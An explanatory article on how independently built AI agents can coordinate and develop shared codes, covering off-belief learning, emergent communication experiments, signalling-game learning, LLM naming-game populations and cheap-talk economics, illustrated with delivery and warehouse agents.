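The colour-hinting result comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), which tries to remove arbitrary conventions without needing a list of symmetries. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) illustrates the method with a card game. Alice draws a red or blue card, and Bob has to guess its colour. If he is right, they each win $5. Alice can send him the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card.

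Partners trained together would use the free numbers. If Bob is a stranger, the numbers are useless and his guess is worth $2.50 on average, so Alice should pay the dollar and be sure of $4.

In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but plans ahead assuming that both will play well from now on. Bob therefore learns nothing about the card from a 1 or a 2, since a random player might send either number with any card. He can still learn the color by seeing the card, because a red card is red even if Alice turned it over by accident. Alice finds that she can influence Bob by showing him the card but not by sending a number.

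The two assumptions have to be separate. If Alice expected Bob to keep acting at random, she would see no point in showing him the card, because he would ignore it.

Hu and colleagues tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can switch on a lamp without affecting the score, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. They trained ten pairs of agents with each method and then mixed the partners. Self-play agents used the lamp and scored +10 with about half of their new partners and −10 with the rest. Agents trained against a fully random partner ended the game immediately for a score of +1. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored +5 with every partner.

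Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has a single solution in turn-based games once the designers fix the random strategy and one other setting. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same agent. The proof doesn't cover simultaneous choices. If two players must choose the same lever at the same time, and the two levers are equal, off-belief learning can settle on either.

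An agent that ignores what its partner's choices imply loses useful information, so Hu and colleagues also apply the method in levels. A level 2 agent assumes past actions came from a level 1 agent instead of a random one. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner saw a reason not to make it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and so on. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi.

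| Training method | With itself | With a separate run of the same method | With a colour-hinting agent | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had a different network design, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, a pair at level 1 can get almost 21 of the 25 points without any conventions. Level 4 agents get nearly all the rest and still work with strangers. The last column uses a program trained on records of people's games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use such programs in place of people because tests with people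 are expensive.

Researchers have since had language models play these games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes the cat-and-dog game, Hanabi and a smaller game called Tiny Hanabi. The original Tiny Hanabi had only one best way to play, so it posed no coordination problem for strangers. The researchers had to change the payoffs so that there were two equally good conventions and a safe alternative.

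### Making symbols unequal

The warehouse agent wouldn't learn what the letters A, B and C mean from either method. Other-Play shuffles the letters between sender and receiver in every training game, so on average a letter carries no information. Off-belief learning treats the letter as random. Agents trained either way ignore the letters and look for another option, such as opening the lorry's doors. If there isn't one, the warehouse agent has to guess.

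A better training method couldn't change this as long as the letters are interchangeable. But agents can work out a code by reasoning if some messages carry larger penalties than others and some meanings are more common, as the opening example showed.

*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents trained apart can understand each other, using simulated robot arms that communicate by moving. Large movements take more energy than small ones, which any arm's designer would know. The sensible code therefore uses the lowest-energy gesture for the most common meaning, the next lowest for the second most common, and so on. With five meanings, the researchers set the frequencies at roughly 44%, 22%, 14%, 11% and 9%.

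They first tried a simpler version with ten possible actions, each requiring its own amount of energy. When training used only the frequencies, agents trained apart scored 0.15. Including energy in training as well raised the score to 0.58. This was a modest improvement over always guessing the most common meaning, which would have scored 0.44.

The task was harder with robot arms, where an observer studied some arms and then had to interpret others it had never seen. With five meanings, an observer that watched the whole movement was right 37% of the time, worse than always guessing the most common meaning. An observer that received only the amount of energy used was right 76% of the time. With ten meanings, the figures were 30% and 61%. The arms had mostly put the shared code into their movements, but the observers failed to work out which feature of a movement to attend to. The order of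 the rarest meanings also kept changing during training, because giving the lower-energy gesture to a meaning with a frequency of 11% instead of one with 9% gains little.

A second difficulty arises when several actions have the same cost. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) used 17 actions with five different costs. One action had the lowest cost, and the other 16 were in four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. Agents trained by self-play chose one action from each group and gave it a meaning. They scored 0.95 with their training partners and 0.24 with strangers, who had often chosen a different action from the same group.

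The solution is to give all equivalent actions the same meaning. Other-Play finds this code if the equivalences are supplied, while Bullard and colleagues' method finds the equivalences itself. It trains several pairs of agents separately, looks for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's, and applies Other-Play with those relabellings. It repeats this until agents do as well with strangers as with their partners. Agents trained this way scored 0.93 with strangers, as high as when the researchers supplied the equivalences.

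The researchers then removed each kind of inequality in turn.

| Strangers' score | All meanings equally common | Some meanings more common |
|---|---|---|
| All actions cost the same | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Some actions cost more | 0.20 | 0.93 |

This works only if some meanings are more common than others and some gestures take less effort than others. If all the meanings are equally common, the agents can agree on which gesture is easiest but not on which meaning to give it. They also can't match meanings to gestures if every gesture takes the same effort, because then they can rank only the meanings.

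Some signals take more energy for a robot's body to produce than others, but software agents often have no equivalent difference. Sending A over a network takes as much energy as sending B. Designers could add artificial penalties for some signals, but both companies would have to choose the same penalties, and they could just as easily agree on the code itself.

A difference between otherwise equal options can also arise during the meeting. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds shared attention to Other-Play. Two agents have to pick the same card without exchanging messages, and the cards give them no reason to prefer one over another. Each agent can see where the other is directing its attention, so the two can settle on a card they are both attending to.

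### Training agents to set up a code on the spot

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often introduce conventions partway through a game, which off-belief learning can't do. Some researchers have since trained agents to do this. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooking game for testing cooperation, includes kitchens where agents need to form a protocol during the test.

*Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (Cope and Schoots, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration, using a much smaller game. The game has three possible observations and five symbols, which allow 60 codes. One agent is the teacher and the other is the student. In the first phase, both see each of the three observations in turn, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. In the second phase, only the teacher sees an observation. It sends a symbol, and the student has to say what the teacher saw.

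An ideal student would treat the first phase as a lesson. But agents trained by ordinary self-play don't need lessons, because they can settle on one permanent code over many games. The agents in the experiment did this and scored perfectly with their training partners. With strangers they were right 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Cope and Schoots tried two ways to make a permanent code useless. In channel permutation, the program shuffles all five symbols at the start of each game and keeps that arrangement until the game ends. If the teacher's A arrives as D in the lesson, it also arrives as D in the test. The teacher can keep the same code from game to game, but the student sees a new one each time and has to learn it from the lesson.

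In message mutation, the program sometimes replaces a symbol during the lesson with one that hasn't appeared in that game. If the teacher sends A for the first observation and the student receives D, the teacher has to use D for that observation in the test. Training also has to reward both agents for following the code from the lesson. That reward wasn't enough by itself, since strangers did worst when the mutation rate was zero.

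The researchers removed all shuffling and mutation before pairing agents that had trained apart. They also tested each agent separately with randomly chosen codes. In the table, 1 is the best possible score in every column.

| Training | Student follows a new code | Teacher follows a new code | Teacher uses distinct symbols | Strangers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
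| Permutation of all five symbols | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mutation of 30% of messages | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mutation of every message | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

More mutation exposes agents to more codes, and agents trained with every message mutated were perfect at following a code that someone else had set up. But they were poor at setting one up themselves. During training, the program replaced every symbol in the lesson with a fresh one, so the three observations always ended up with different symbols whatever the teacher sent. The teacher never had to learn to choose distinct symbols. Once the mutation stopped, the teacher tended to repeat symbols, and a student can't learn much from a lesson in which frozen, chilled and dry goods are all called A. The teacher scored 0.38 for distinct symbols, close to the minimum of 0.33, which would mean using one symbol for everything.

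Each method has drawbacks. Permutation took longer to train and needed more adjustment. It also produced teachers that couldn't adapt to a code they hadn't chosen, though this game never required them to. Mutation requires designers to identify which part of an interaction is the lesson, and 30% may not be the best mutation rate for another task.

The unfamiliar agents in this experiment still had a lot in common. They had trained on the same game with the same method, and both treated the first three messages as lessons and the fourth as a test. They also saw the same observation during each lesson, as when the warehouse agent names a crate that both agents can see. Given all this, a few lines of ordinary code would accomplish the same thing. Cope and Schoots show, with only three observations and five symbols, that agents can learn this behaviour.

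Two companies could therefore agree only that each agent will begin by naming a set of public examples, and let the agents choose which sets to name.

### Drawing for strangers

The symbols A and B can swap meanings, but a drawing of a fish can't easily swap with a drawing of a loaf because it looks more like a fish. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested whether agents could use such resemblances to understand each other without first being taught each other's signals. A sender looks at a picture and draws up to 20 straight lines, and a receiver picks the matching picture out of ten. The sender and receiver see different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten 7s, so copying exact details doesn't help.

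Kim trained 16 groups of agents separately. Within each group, every agent both drew for the others and interpreted their drawings, and training stopped when the group reached a fixed accuracy among its own members. Agents from one group then drew for agents from another, who would be right 10% of the time by guessing.

| Pictures | Accuracy within a group | Strangers, groups of one | Strangers, largest groups |
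|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 22.9% | 89.8% (256 agents) |
| Small photographs of objects | 60% | 15.7% | 46.0% (64 agents) |

In the groups of one, strangers understood the drawings only slightly more often than chance, even though the agents could have drawn pictures that resembled what they stood for. An agent that draws only for its own receiver can make a 7 look like anything, as long as that receiver recognizes it.

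Having many partners isn't enough either. A group of 256 agents that used interchangeable letters might all learn the same code, but another group would have no reason to choose that code. Kim cites earlier work with symbols in which larger groups brought diminishing returns, though he didn't run his own experiment with symbols for comparison.

Having many partners seems to favor drawings that resemble the pictures, because an agent can't rely on one partner's habits, but all its partners can use what the picture looks like. As groups grew, their drawings became more like reference sketches that a program had made purely to resemble the pictures. Agents whose drawings were closer to these references also did better with strangers, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74 in magnitude. Group size affected both measures, so the correlations can't show how much of the improvement came from resemblance.

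Kim also tested groups in which one receiver served many senders, or one sender drew for many receivers. Strangers' accuracy rose much more slowly as these groups grew, perhaps because everyone else could adapt to the habits of the single receiver or sender. Making the individual networks larger did not improve accuracy comparably.

The total amount of training grew only roughly in proportion to the group's size, although the number of possible combinations of sender and receiver grows with the square of the size, reaching 65,536 for a group of 256. This suggests that the agents weren't learning a separate code for each partner.

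All the groups learned from the same pictures and used the same network design. Even in the largest groups, the drawings still looked highly abstract to people. The agents may therefore have converged partly on features that this kind of network picks out easily, but that an unfamiliar agent with a different kind of network might miss.

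## What happens when the counterpart is learning too?

An agent can work out a fixed code from enough evidence. If its counterpart is also learning, the code may change in the meantime, and a delivery can fail because the agent relied on a conclusion that was correct only for the earlier code.

Both agents were learning in the earlier example, where each switched codes after every failure and so they never matched. Suppose each agent instead tosses a coin after a failure and switches only if it lands heads. They match when exactly one of them switches, which happens half the time, so they need two more rounds on average. If the delivery agent always keeps its code and the warehouse agent always switches to match it, they need only one.

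If neither agent has a role and both switch with the same probability p, the chance that exactly one switches is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. If p is 0.9 or 0.1, it takes between five and six rounds on average for exactly one agent to switch.

Two companies can agree on which agent will follow the other's code without agreeing on the code itself. *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, suggests a rule like this for computer networks with two types of node, where messages pass only between different types. One type picks an arbitrary code and keeps it, and the other conforms. MCP and A2A already distinguish clients from servers, so either standard could specify which side follows. Two delivery agents that meet as equals have no such distinction to rely on.

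### Learning from a failed first round

Agents with no shared names for their options can still tell the options apart by how they were used before. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) worked out optimal play for certain repeated games in which the players have identical preferences but several equilibria to choose from. In some of their examples, players use precedents as focal points, which are options that stand out from the rest. For instance, once two players have matched, both can repeat the choices they made.

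A failure can be just as useful. Suppose there are three interchangeable codes, and each agent can see which one the other used. If they choose different codes in the first round, only one code remains that neither has tried, so both can choose it and match in the second. With two codes, none is left over, so the agents have to keep choosing at random until they match. Three codes are therefore easier than two, taking 1.67 rounds on average instead of 2. With ten codes, the agents will probably miss at first, but they can then ignore the eight codes neither used and choose at random between the other two. This takes 2.8 rounds on average.

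Haller and Crawford also give examples in which a player sometimes starts with a move that is bad in itself, hoping to create a useful precedent. For example, an agent might sit out a round. If its counterpart uses one of two codes in that round, that code becomes the only one either agent has used, and both can adopt it.

### Learning from success alone

In a signalling game, the agents usually can't see each other's codes. They know only the letter and whether the delivery succeeded. Argiento and colleagues analysed a very simple way of learning from this, here with two kinds of goods and two letters:

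1. The delivery agent has an urn for each kind of goods, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The warehouse agent has an urn for each letter, containing one ball marked "frozen" and one marked "dry".
2. When a lorry arrives, the delivery agent draws a ball at random from the urn for those goods and sends the letter on it.
3. The warehouse agent draws a ball from the urn for that letter and opens the bay marked on it.
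4. Both agents put their balls back. If the bay was right, each also adds another ball of the kind it drew.

The first success raises the overall success rate only from 50% to 51%. Suppose the delivery agent sends A for a frozen load and the warehouse agent opens the frozen bay. Both now favour that choice by two balls to one, which raises the success rate for frozen loads from 50% to 61%. But if the delivery agent sends A for a dry load, the warehouse agent is now more likely to open the wrong bay, so the success rate for dry loads falls to 42%. Dry loads now succeed more often with B than with A, so B gradually comes to mean dry.

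Argiento and colleagues proved that if both kinds of goods are equally common, the learners' success rate approaches 100% with probability 1, and the two codes are equally likely to emerge. The learners therefore never get stuck in a pooling equilibrium.

The theorem describes long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to emerge. Jeffrey Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, found that in runs of a million rounds, pairs typically succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. In 3 of 1,000 runs, the success rate was still below 80%, although these pairs also approached a perfect code eventually.

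### One letter for two kinds of goods

With more than two kinds of goods, a perfect code is no longer certain. In Barrett's simulations, the share of pairs that failed to develop one was 9.6% with three kinds of goods and three letters, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight of each.

With three kinds of goods, the failed pairs got stuck using one message for two kinds. In one run, two letters had come to mean the same thing, say A and B for frozen goods, which left only C for both chilled and dry.

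To escape, the delivery agent would have to start using B for dry goods. But the warehouse agent opens the frozen bay when it receives B, so the attempt fails and adds no balls to either urn.

More practice didn't solve the problem. With four kinds of goods, the failure rate was 22% after a million rounds and 19% in a smaller set of runs that lasted 100 million. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that these flaws can be permanent. A pair's expected success rate rises on average and settles at some level, but the pair has a nonzero chance of settling on a code that has synonyms or uses one letter for several states.

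Pairs are more likely to succeed when they have more letters than kinds of goods. In one set of 200 runs with three kinds of goods, 12% of pairs failed with three letters, 1.5% with four and none with five. The successful codes with spare letters contained synonyms, which did no harm.

Learning is harder when some kinds of load are more common than others. With three equally common kinds, 92% of runs produced a perfect code. When one kind made up half of all loads, only 42% of runs did, and when it made up 80%, none of 100 runs did. In 37 of those 100 runs, the pair succeeded 80% of the time, no better than always opening the bay for the most common kind. In *Signals*, Skyrms likewise calls unequal probabilities "bad news" for a related model of evolution. For agents trained apart, however, unequal frequencies made it easier to identify the same code.

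Pairs can also escape a bad code by forgetting it. Barrett changed the rule so that a failure removed a ball of the kind the agent had drawn, as long as at least one remained. The table shows how many pairs had a perfect or nearly perfect code after a million rounds.

| Balls added after a success | Balls removed after a failure | Four kinds of goods | Eight kinds of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
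| 3 | 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |

Equal rewards and penalties worked best with four kinds of goods and worst with eight. Beginners fail more often when there are more kinds, so a heavy penalty can remove balls faster than successes add them. An agent that doesn't know the size of its counterpart's vocabulary can't tell in advance which ratio of rewards to penalties to use.

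Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* proves that a different rule, which breaks each choice into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, always reaches a perfect code. The proof covers any number of states, however often each occurs, provided there are as many signals as states. But in all these models both sides learn the same way, which an agent can't assume about an unfamiliar counterpart.

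### Keeping one code and learning the other

Two agents can learn at the same time without constantly readjusting to each other's changes if each keeps its own code and learns only to interpret the other's. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006), in *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment*, studied agents that do this while working on a shared task.

Each agent keeps a table of the probability that each foreign word matches each of its own words. Suppose an agent calls the four squares of a small grid 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its counterpart calls them A, B, C and D. The agent already knows that A means 2. When it first receives C, it gives squares 1, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each and goes to square 1. If the counterpart meant that square, then C means 1, and B must be 3 or 4. If not, C must be 3 or 4, with equal probability.

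Goldman and colleagues proved that such agents eventually act as well as they would with a common language, under three conditions:

- Messages cost nothing.
- Each agent's language can express everything it observes and every action it can take.
- After an agent misreads a message, its next observation makes the correct reading more likely than the mistaken one, and the same holds whenever that situation comes up again.

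Without the third condition, an agent could keep acting on a misreading and never see any evidence against it. The agents also need a model of their surroundings to calculate what each observation implies. The theorem guarantees good decisions only once the agents have learned enough, so it doesn't cover harm done before then.

In an experiment on a 25×25 grid, agents that had a separate name for every square needed an average of 156 turns each to learn the other's names. With pairs of coordinates they needed 27, because each number they learned applied to a whole row or column. But a failed guess didn't reveal which coordinate was wrong, so the agents had to keep track of as many as 13,812 possible translations at once, and the computation took two minutes instead of half a second. Telling them how many coordinates they had got right greatly reduced the number of turns, possible translations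 and computing time.

In a second experiment, two agents controlled the pumps and valves of a factory. Each had a vocabulary of 100 words, and they needed about 12,000 steps to learn all of them. After 2,900 steps they had learned a quarter of the vocabulary but earned only about 6% of their final total reward. After 6,200 steps they had learned half of it and earned 27%. Their reward per step came close to the maximum well before they had learned the last words, which referred to rare situations. An agent could therefore stop learning early if it can tolerate a misunderstanding when one of those situations arises.

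### Noticing that something is a signal

Agents that see the same scene can build a vocabulary without working on a task. *An Algorithm for Bootstrapping Communications* (Beal, 2004) describes how two agents can create a simple language using only their observations of a shared environment. They learn words and roles, such as which thing is acting on which, in time proportional to the size of the problem. As complexity increases, communication gets gradually worse instead of breaking down.

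Neither agent learns anything new from a word for something both can already see. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) makes a similar point about someone rubbing their stomach. If the gesture is enough to show that they are hungry, the word "hungry" only duplicates it. Words learned from a shared scene become useful later, when only one agent can see what they refer to.

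All these learners know which events are messages. In *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) tested whether people could learn to communicate without knowing this. Two players each moved a stick figure around their own box of four coloured squares. They could see both figures move, but only the colours in their own box. They scored a point if they finished on the same colour, and the boxes always had at least one colour in common. The players never met and could communicate only through their figures' movements.

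Five of the 12 pairs reported no communication, although everyone spoke a language fluently. Their longest runs of successive points ranged from 3 to 7, compared with 14 to 83 for the other seven pairs.

Five of the successful pairs developed a code in much the same way. First, both players settled on a default colour, such as red, and went straight to it whenever they could. Eventually one player had no red square and made an odd movement instead, such as going back and forth along one side of the box, which meant roughly "No red!" The other player noticed and chose a different colour, even though red was available. After several such rounds they settled on a second colour, say blue, and the movement came to mean "blue". After that, they easily agreed on signals for the other two colours.

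The odd movement stood out because the player had gone straight to red in earlier rounds. If both players had been changing their habits every round, most movements would have looked odd, so none would have stood out as a message.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) argue in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* that probably only humans can show that they intend to communicate. They compared people with what evolution tends to produce and didn't test language models. Agents with a message channel don't need this ability, but two delivery vehicles that meet at a narrow gate without one might.

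### From pairs to groups

Two agents that learn together can understand each other without sharing a code. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to find the more valuable of two items and pick it up together. Each agent could see the value of only one item, so they had to exchange messages. They succeeded together more than 95% of the time, but each failed when paired with a copy of itself, because it had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own.

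This is enough for two agents that only meet each other, but a third agent would have to learn two codes. The researchers dealt with this by training larger groups and sometimes pairing an agent with itself. When they arranged agents in a ring, where each practised only with itself and its immediate neighbours, agents closer together developed more similar languages.

The naming game is a simple model of how a group can settle on one word for an object. Two agents meet at random, and the speaker uses a word it knows for the object, or invents one if it knows none. If the hearer also knows the word, both forget all their other words for the object. Otherwise the hearer adds the word to its list. Repeated meetings lead the whole group to a single word, although no agent is aiming for this.

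*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested a version of this game with language models. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last five rounds, but they weren't told that they belonged to a group or who their partner was.

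The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, and each group ran a single model. Every group settled on one letter, and all except those running Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. These models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show how groups that mix different models would behave.

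### A preference that no single agent has

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. But a group could also favour a letter when its members had no initial preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M. In their first round, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. In the second, agents that had succeeded kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. Two agents that started with opposite letters and met again would therefore almost always swap letters and fail again.

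By the third round, the agents behaved differently depending on their histories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M 85% of the time. One that had failed with Q and then M chose M 55% of the time. If these two agents met, they would match 53% of the time, and about seven in eight of those matches would be on M. Each success makes an agent more likely to keep its letter, so M spreads through the group. A developer who tested only an agent's first choice would have missed this preference.

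The researchers also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people in which the threshold was 25%. Among language models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

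A newcomer that never changes its code can therefore sometimes impose it on an established group, but in other cases it will keep failing. Such an agent may also be malicious, and Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use this effect to steer a group's conventions.

### When should an agent stop adapting?

A counterpart that is learning helps most when the agent gives it time to finish. Suppose the delivery agent uses a fixed code for three kinds of goods, and the warehouse agent finds out only whether each delivery succeeded. If the warehouse agent keeps track of which of the six codes are still possible, it can learn the right one with at most three mistakes. But if the delivery agent changes its code after the first failure, the warehouse agent has to start again. The agent that leads must therefore keep its code fixed through as many failures as the other needs to learn it.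 Agents trained with channel randomisation can learn to lead or to follow, but two such agents still have to avoid choosing the same role.

Experience can sometimes determine which agent adapts to the other. An urn learner with thousands of balls barely changes after one more success, so a beginner will adapt to it. But two experienced learners with opposite codes are worse off than two beginners. Suppose there are two kinds of goods, and every urn contains 1,000 balls for the agent's usual choice and one for the alternative. The two agents will succeed about once in 500 deliveries. Under the basic rule, failures change nothing, so both will keep their old codes for a very long time. If each failure removes a ball, they can start over, but only after roughly 1,000 failed deliveries of each kind.

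A counterpart that learns from everyone it meets can also lose what it has learned from one agent. In Ashery and colleagues' groups of 24, when an agent met a partner again, there was only about a 20% chance that their last meeting was among the five rounds it could still see. An agent can avoid this loss by storing a separate code for each counterpart, provided it can recognize them. If the counterpart keeps one code for everybody, other agents may change it between meetings, so the two agents need to recertify important terms before relying on them again.

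## What does this mean for cooperation between deployed agents?

Agents can want to cooperate and still fail because they have no reliable way to arrange it. Game theorists study this problem with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

Suppose two delivery companies each have half a lorry-load for the same distant town. Their agents can send both loads to a shared depot, where one lorry collects them.

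| The agent's gain | Counterpart uses the depot | Counterpart goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the depot | 4 | 0 |
| Agent goes alone | 3 | 3 |

One agent proposes the depot and has to send its goods before it knows whether its counterpart understood. The counterpart will come if it understood the message and will go alone otherwise. If the probability of understanding is p, the agent earns 4p on average by using the depot, compared with a guaranteed 3 by going alone, so the proposal is worthwhile only if p is above 75%. With a code of three interchangeable letters, p is one third and the agent earns 1.33 on average by using the depot, less than half of what it would earn alone.

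The threshold depends on the payoffs and on how many agents must take part. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a four-player version in which everyone gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, and a player who hunts a hare gets 3. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will all join. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 67% likely to join. With the depot's payoffs, each would have to be 91% likely to join.

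Waiting for an answer makes a proposal much safer. If the agent uses the depot only after a reliable confirmation, it gains 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, minus whatever it loses by waiting. Even at p = 1/3, the agent should wait if it loses less than a third of a unit by doing so. But the counterpart also needs to be confident that its confirmation arrived, and so on. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, points out that many scholars define common knowledge by such an infinite chain, which is probably too strict for people. In practice, two or three levels may be enough, and so may confidence of, say, 90% at each level.

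### What the agents have to convey

A real arrangement needs more than the name of a depot.

| Message | Example | What both agents must understand alike |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "I'll bring six pallets to the depot at 18:00" | The place, the goods and the time zone |
| Offer | "I'll pay 60% of the lorry's hire" | What the hire includes, and that nothing is settled yet |
| Condition | "I'll come only if you confirm by noon" | What counts as confirming |
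| Commitment | "If I don't come, you can keep my €200 deposit" | What counts as not coming, and who decides |

The risk of misunderstanding adds up across the terms of a deal. Even with five certified terms, the combined risk can reach a quarter, the point where the proposal in the depot example stops being worthwhile.

Sometimes an agent only has to communicate its preferences. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers a particular problem, and the other will take either as long as they work together. Once the second researcher knows what the first prefers, they can choose that problem without further discussion. The two delivery agents, however, would still need to exchange plans even if they knew each other's payoffs perfectly, because each wants to use the depot only if the other does.

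The more varied the deals between agents will be, the more vocabulary is worth building. Scuba divers manage with a few hand signs that each have one precise meaning, whereas a full sign language can express almost anything but is ambiguous. Agents that only share lorries could probably manage with a few dozen standard terms.

### When a promise is worth believing

In the depot example, an agent that goes alone gets 3 whatever its counterpart does, so it gains nothing by making a false promise. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) discusses a stag hunt by the economist Robert Aumann in which lying does help the liar. Two stag hunters get 9 each, and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. If only one hunts rabbits, he gets 8 because he has no competition, and the other hunter gets 0. So a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants the other to believe him when he says "I'll hunt stag".

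Farrell and Rabin ask whether a speaker will want to keep a promise if the listener believes it, and whether the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Aumann's game, the speaker will want to keep a promise that is believed, but also wants the listener to believe it when it is false. Aumann concluded that the promise conveys nothing, while Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this and found that people coordinated well if they sent their message before choosing what to hunt.

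Promises work less well in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Each partner gets 1 more by slacking, whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard fails both tests.

### How much a biased counterpart can tell you

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they take no resources to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when two parties' interests partly conflict.

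Suppose a shop's agent knows how urgent a delivery is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The delivery agent chooses a priority on the same scale and wants it to match the urgency. The shop's agent wants a priority 0.1 higher than the urgency. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the priority it gets and the one it wants. Both agents know about this difference and understand every word.

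The shop can't credibly report the exact urgency. If the delivery agent believed the figure, the shop would add 0.1. If the delivery agent then subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the shop would add 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer report can be honest. Suppose the shop says "low" if the urgency is below some value c and "high" if it is above. The delivery agent responds with the midpoint of the range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". At the dividing line, the shop must have no reason to prefer one word to the other. The priority it wants there, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

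c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3

"Low" then covers urgencies from 0 to 0.3 and gets a priority of 0.15, while "high" covers the rest and gets 0.65. A shop with an urgency of 0.25 would like to exaggerate slightly and get a priority of 0.35. Saying "high" would get it 0.30 too much, while saying "low" gets it only 0.20 too little, so it tells the truth.

A third word would not work. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes, shows that neighbouring ranges must differ in length by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if x is zero. In general, N words are possible only if 2 × bias × N × (N − 1) is less than 1.

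| Shop's bias | Most words that can carry different information |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

Even two words reduce the delivery agent's average squared error by 63% compared with no information, and the shop's average loss falls by the same amount. But the agents won't necessarily use them. They can also settle into a pooling equilibrium, in which the shop's messages mean nothing and the delivery agent ignores them.

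When agents' interests conflict, less reliable communication can lead to better outcomes. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) proves that in a model like this one, a small chance of garbled messages can improve the outcome at almost every level of bias. It also describes an earlier example by Roger Myerson, in which a sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time and releases it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty allows honest communication that would be impossible with a reliable pigeon. However, the receiver has to know how often pigeons get lost, and an agent rarely knows how often an unfamiliar agent misunderstands it.

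### Not understood, or not believed?

Farrell and Rabin assume that the players share a rich language, so a listener may disbelieve a message but never fails to understand it. Unfamiliar agents can't assume they share a language. Dean remarks that the words in such a model could just as well be the names of football teams. A delivery agent that didn't know which team stood for "high" would have to learn the shop's code and also allow for its bias.

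The two problems can look the same to the sender, because in both cases the other agent ignores the message. The shop's agent can distinguish them by sending a message about something neither side has reason to lie about, such as which gate is open. If the lorry goes to the right gate but the delivery agent still ignores claims about urgency, it probably understands the shop's agent but doesn't believe it.

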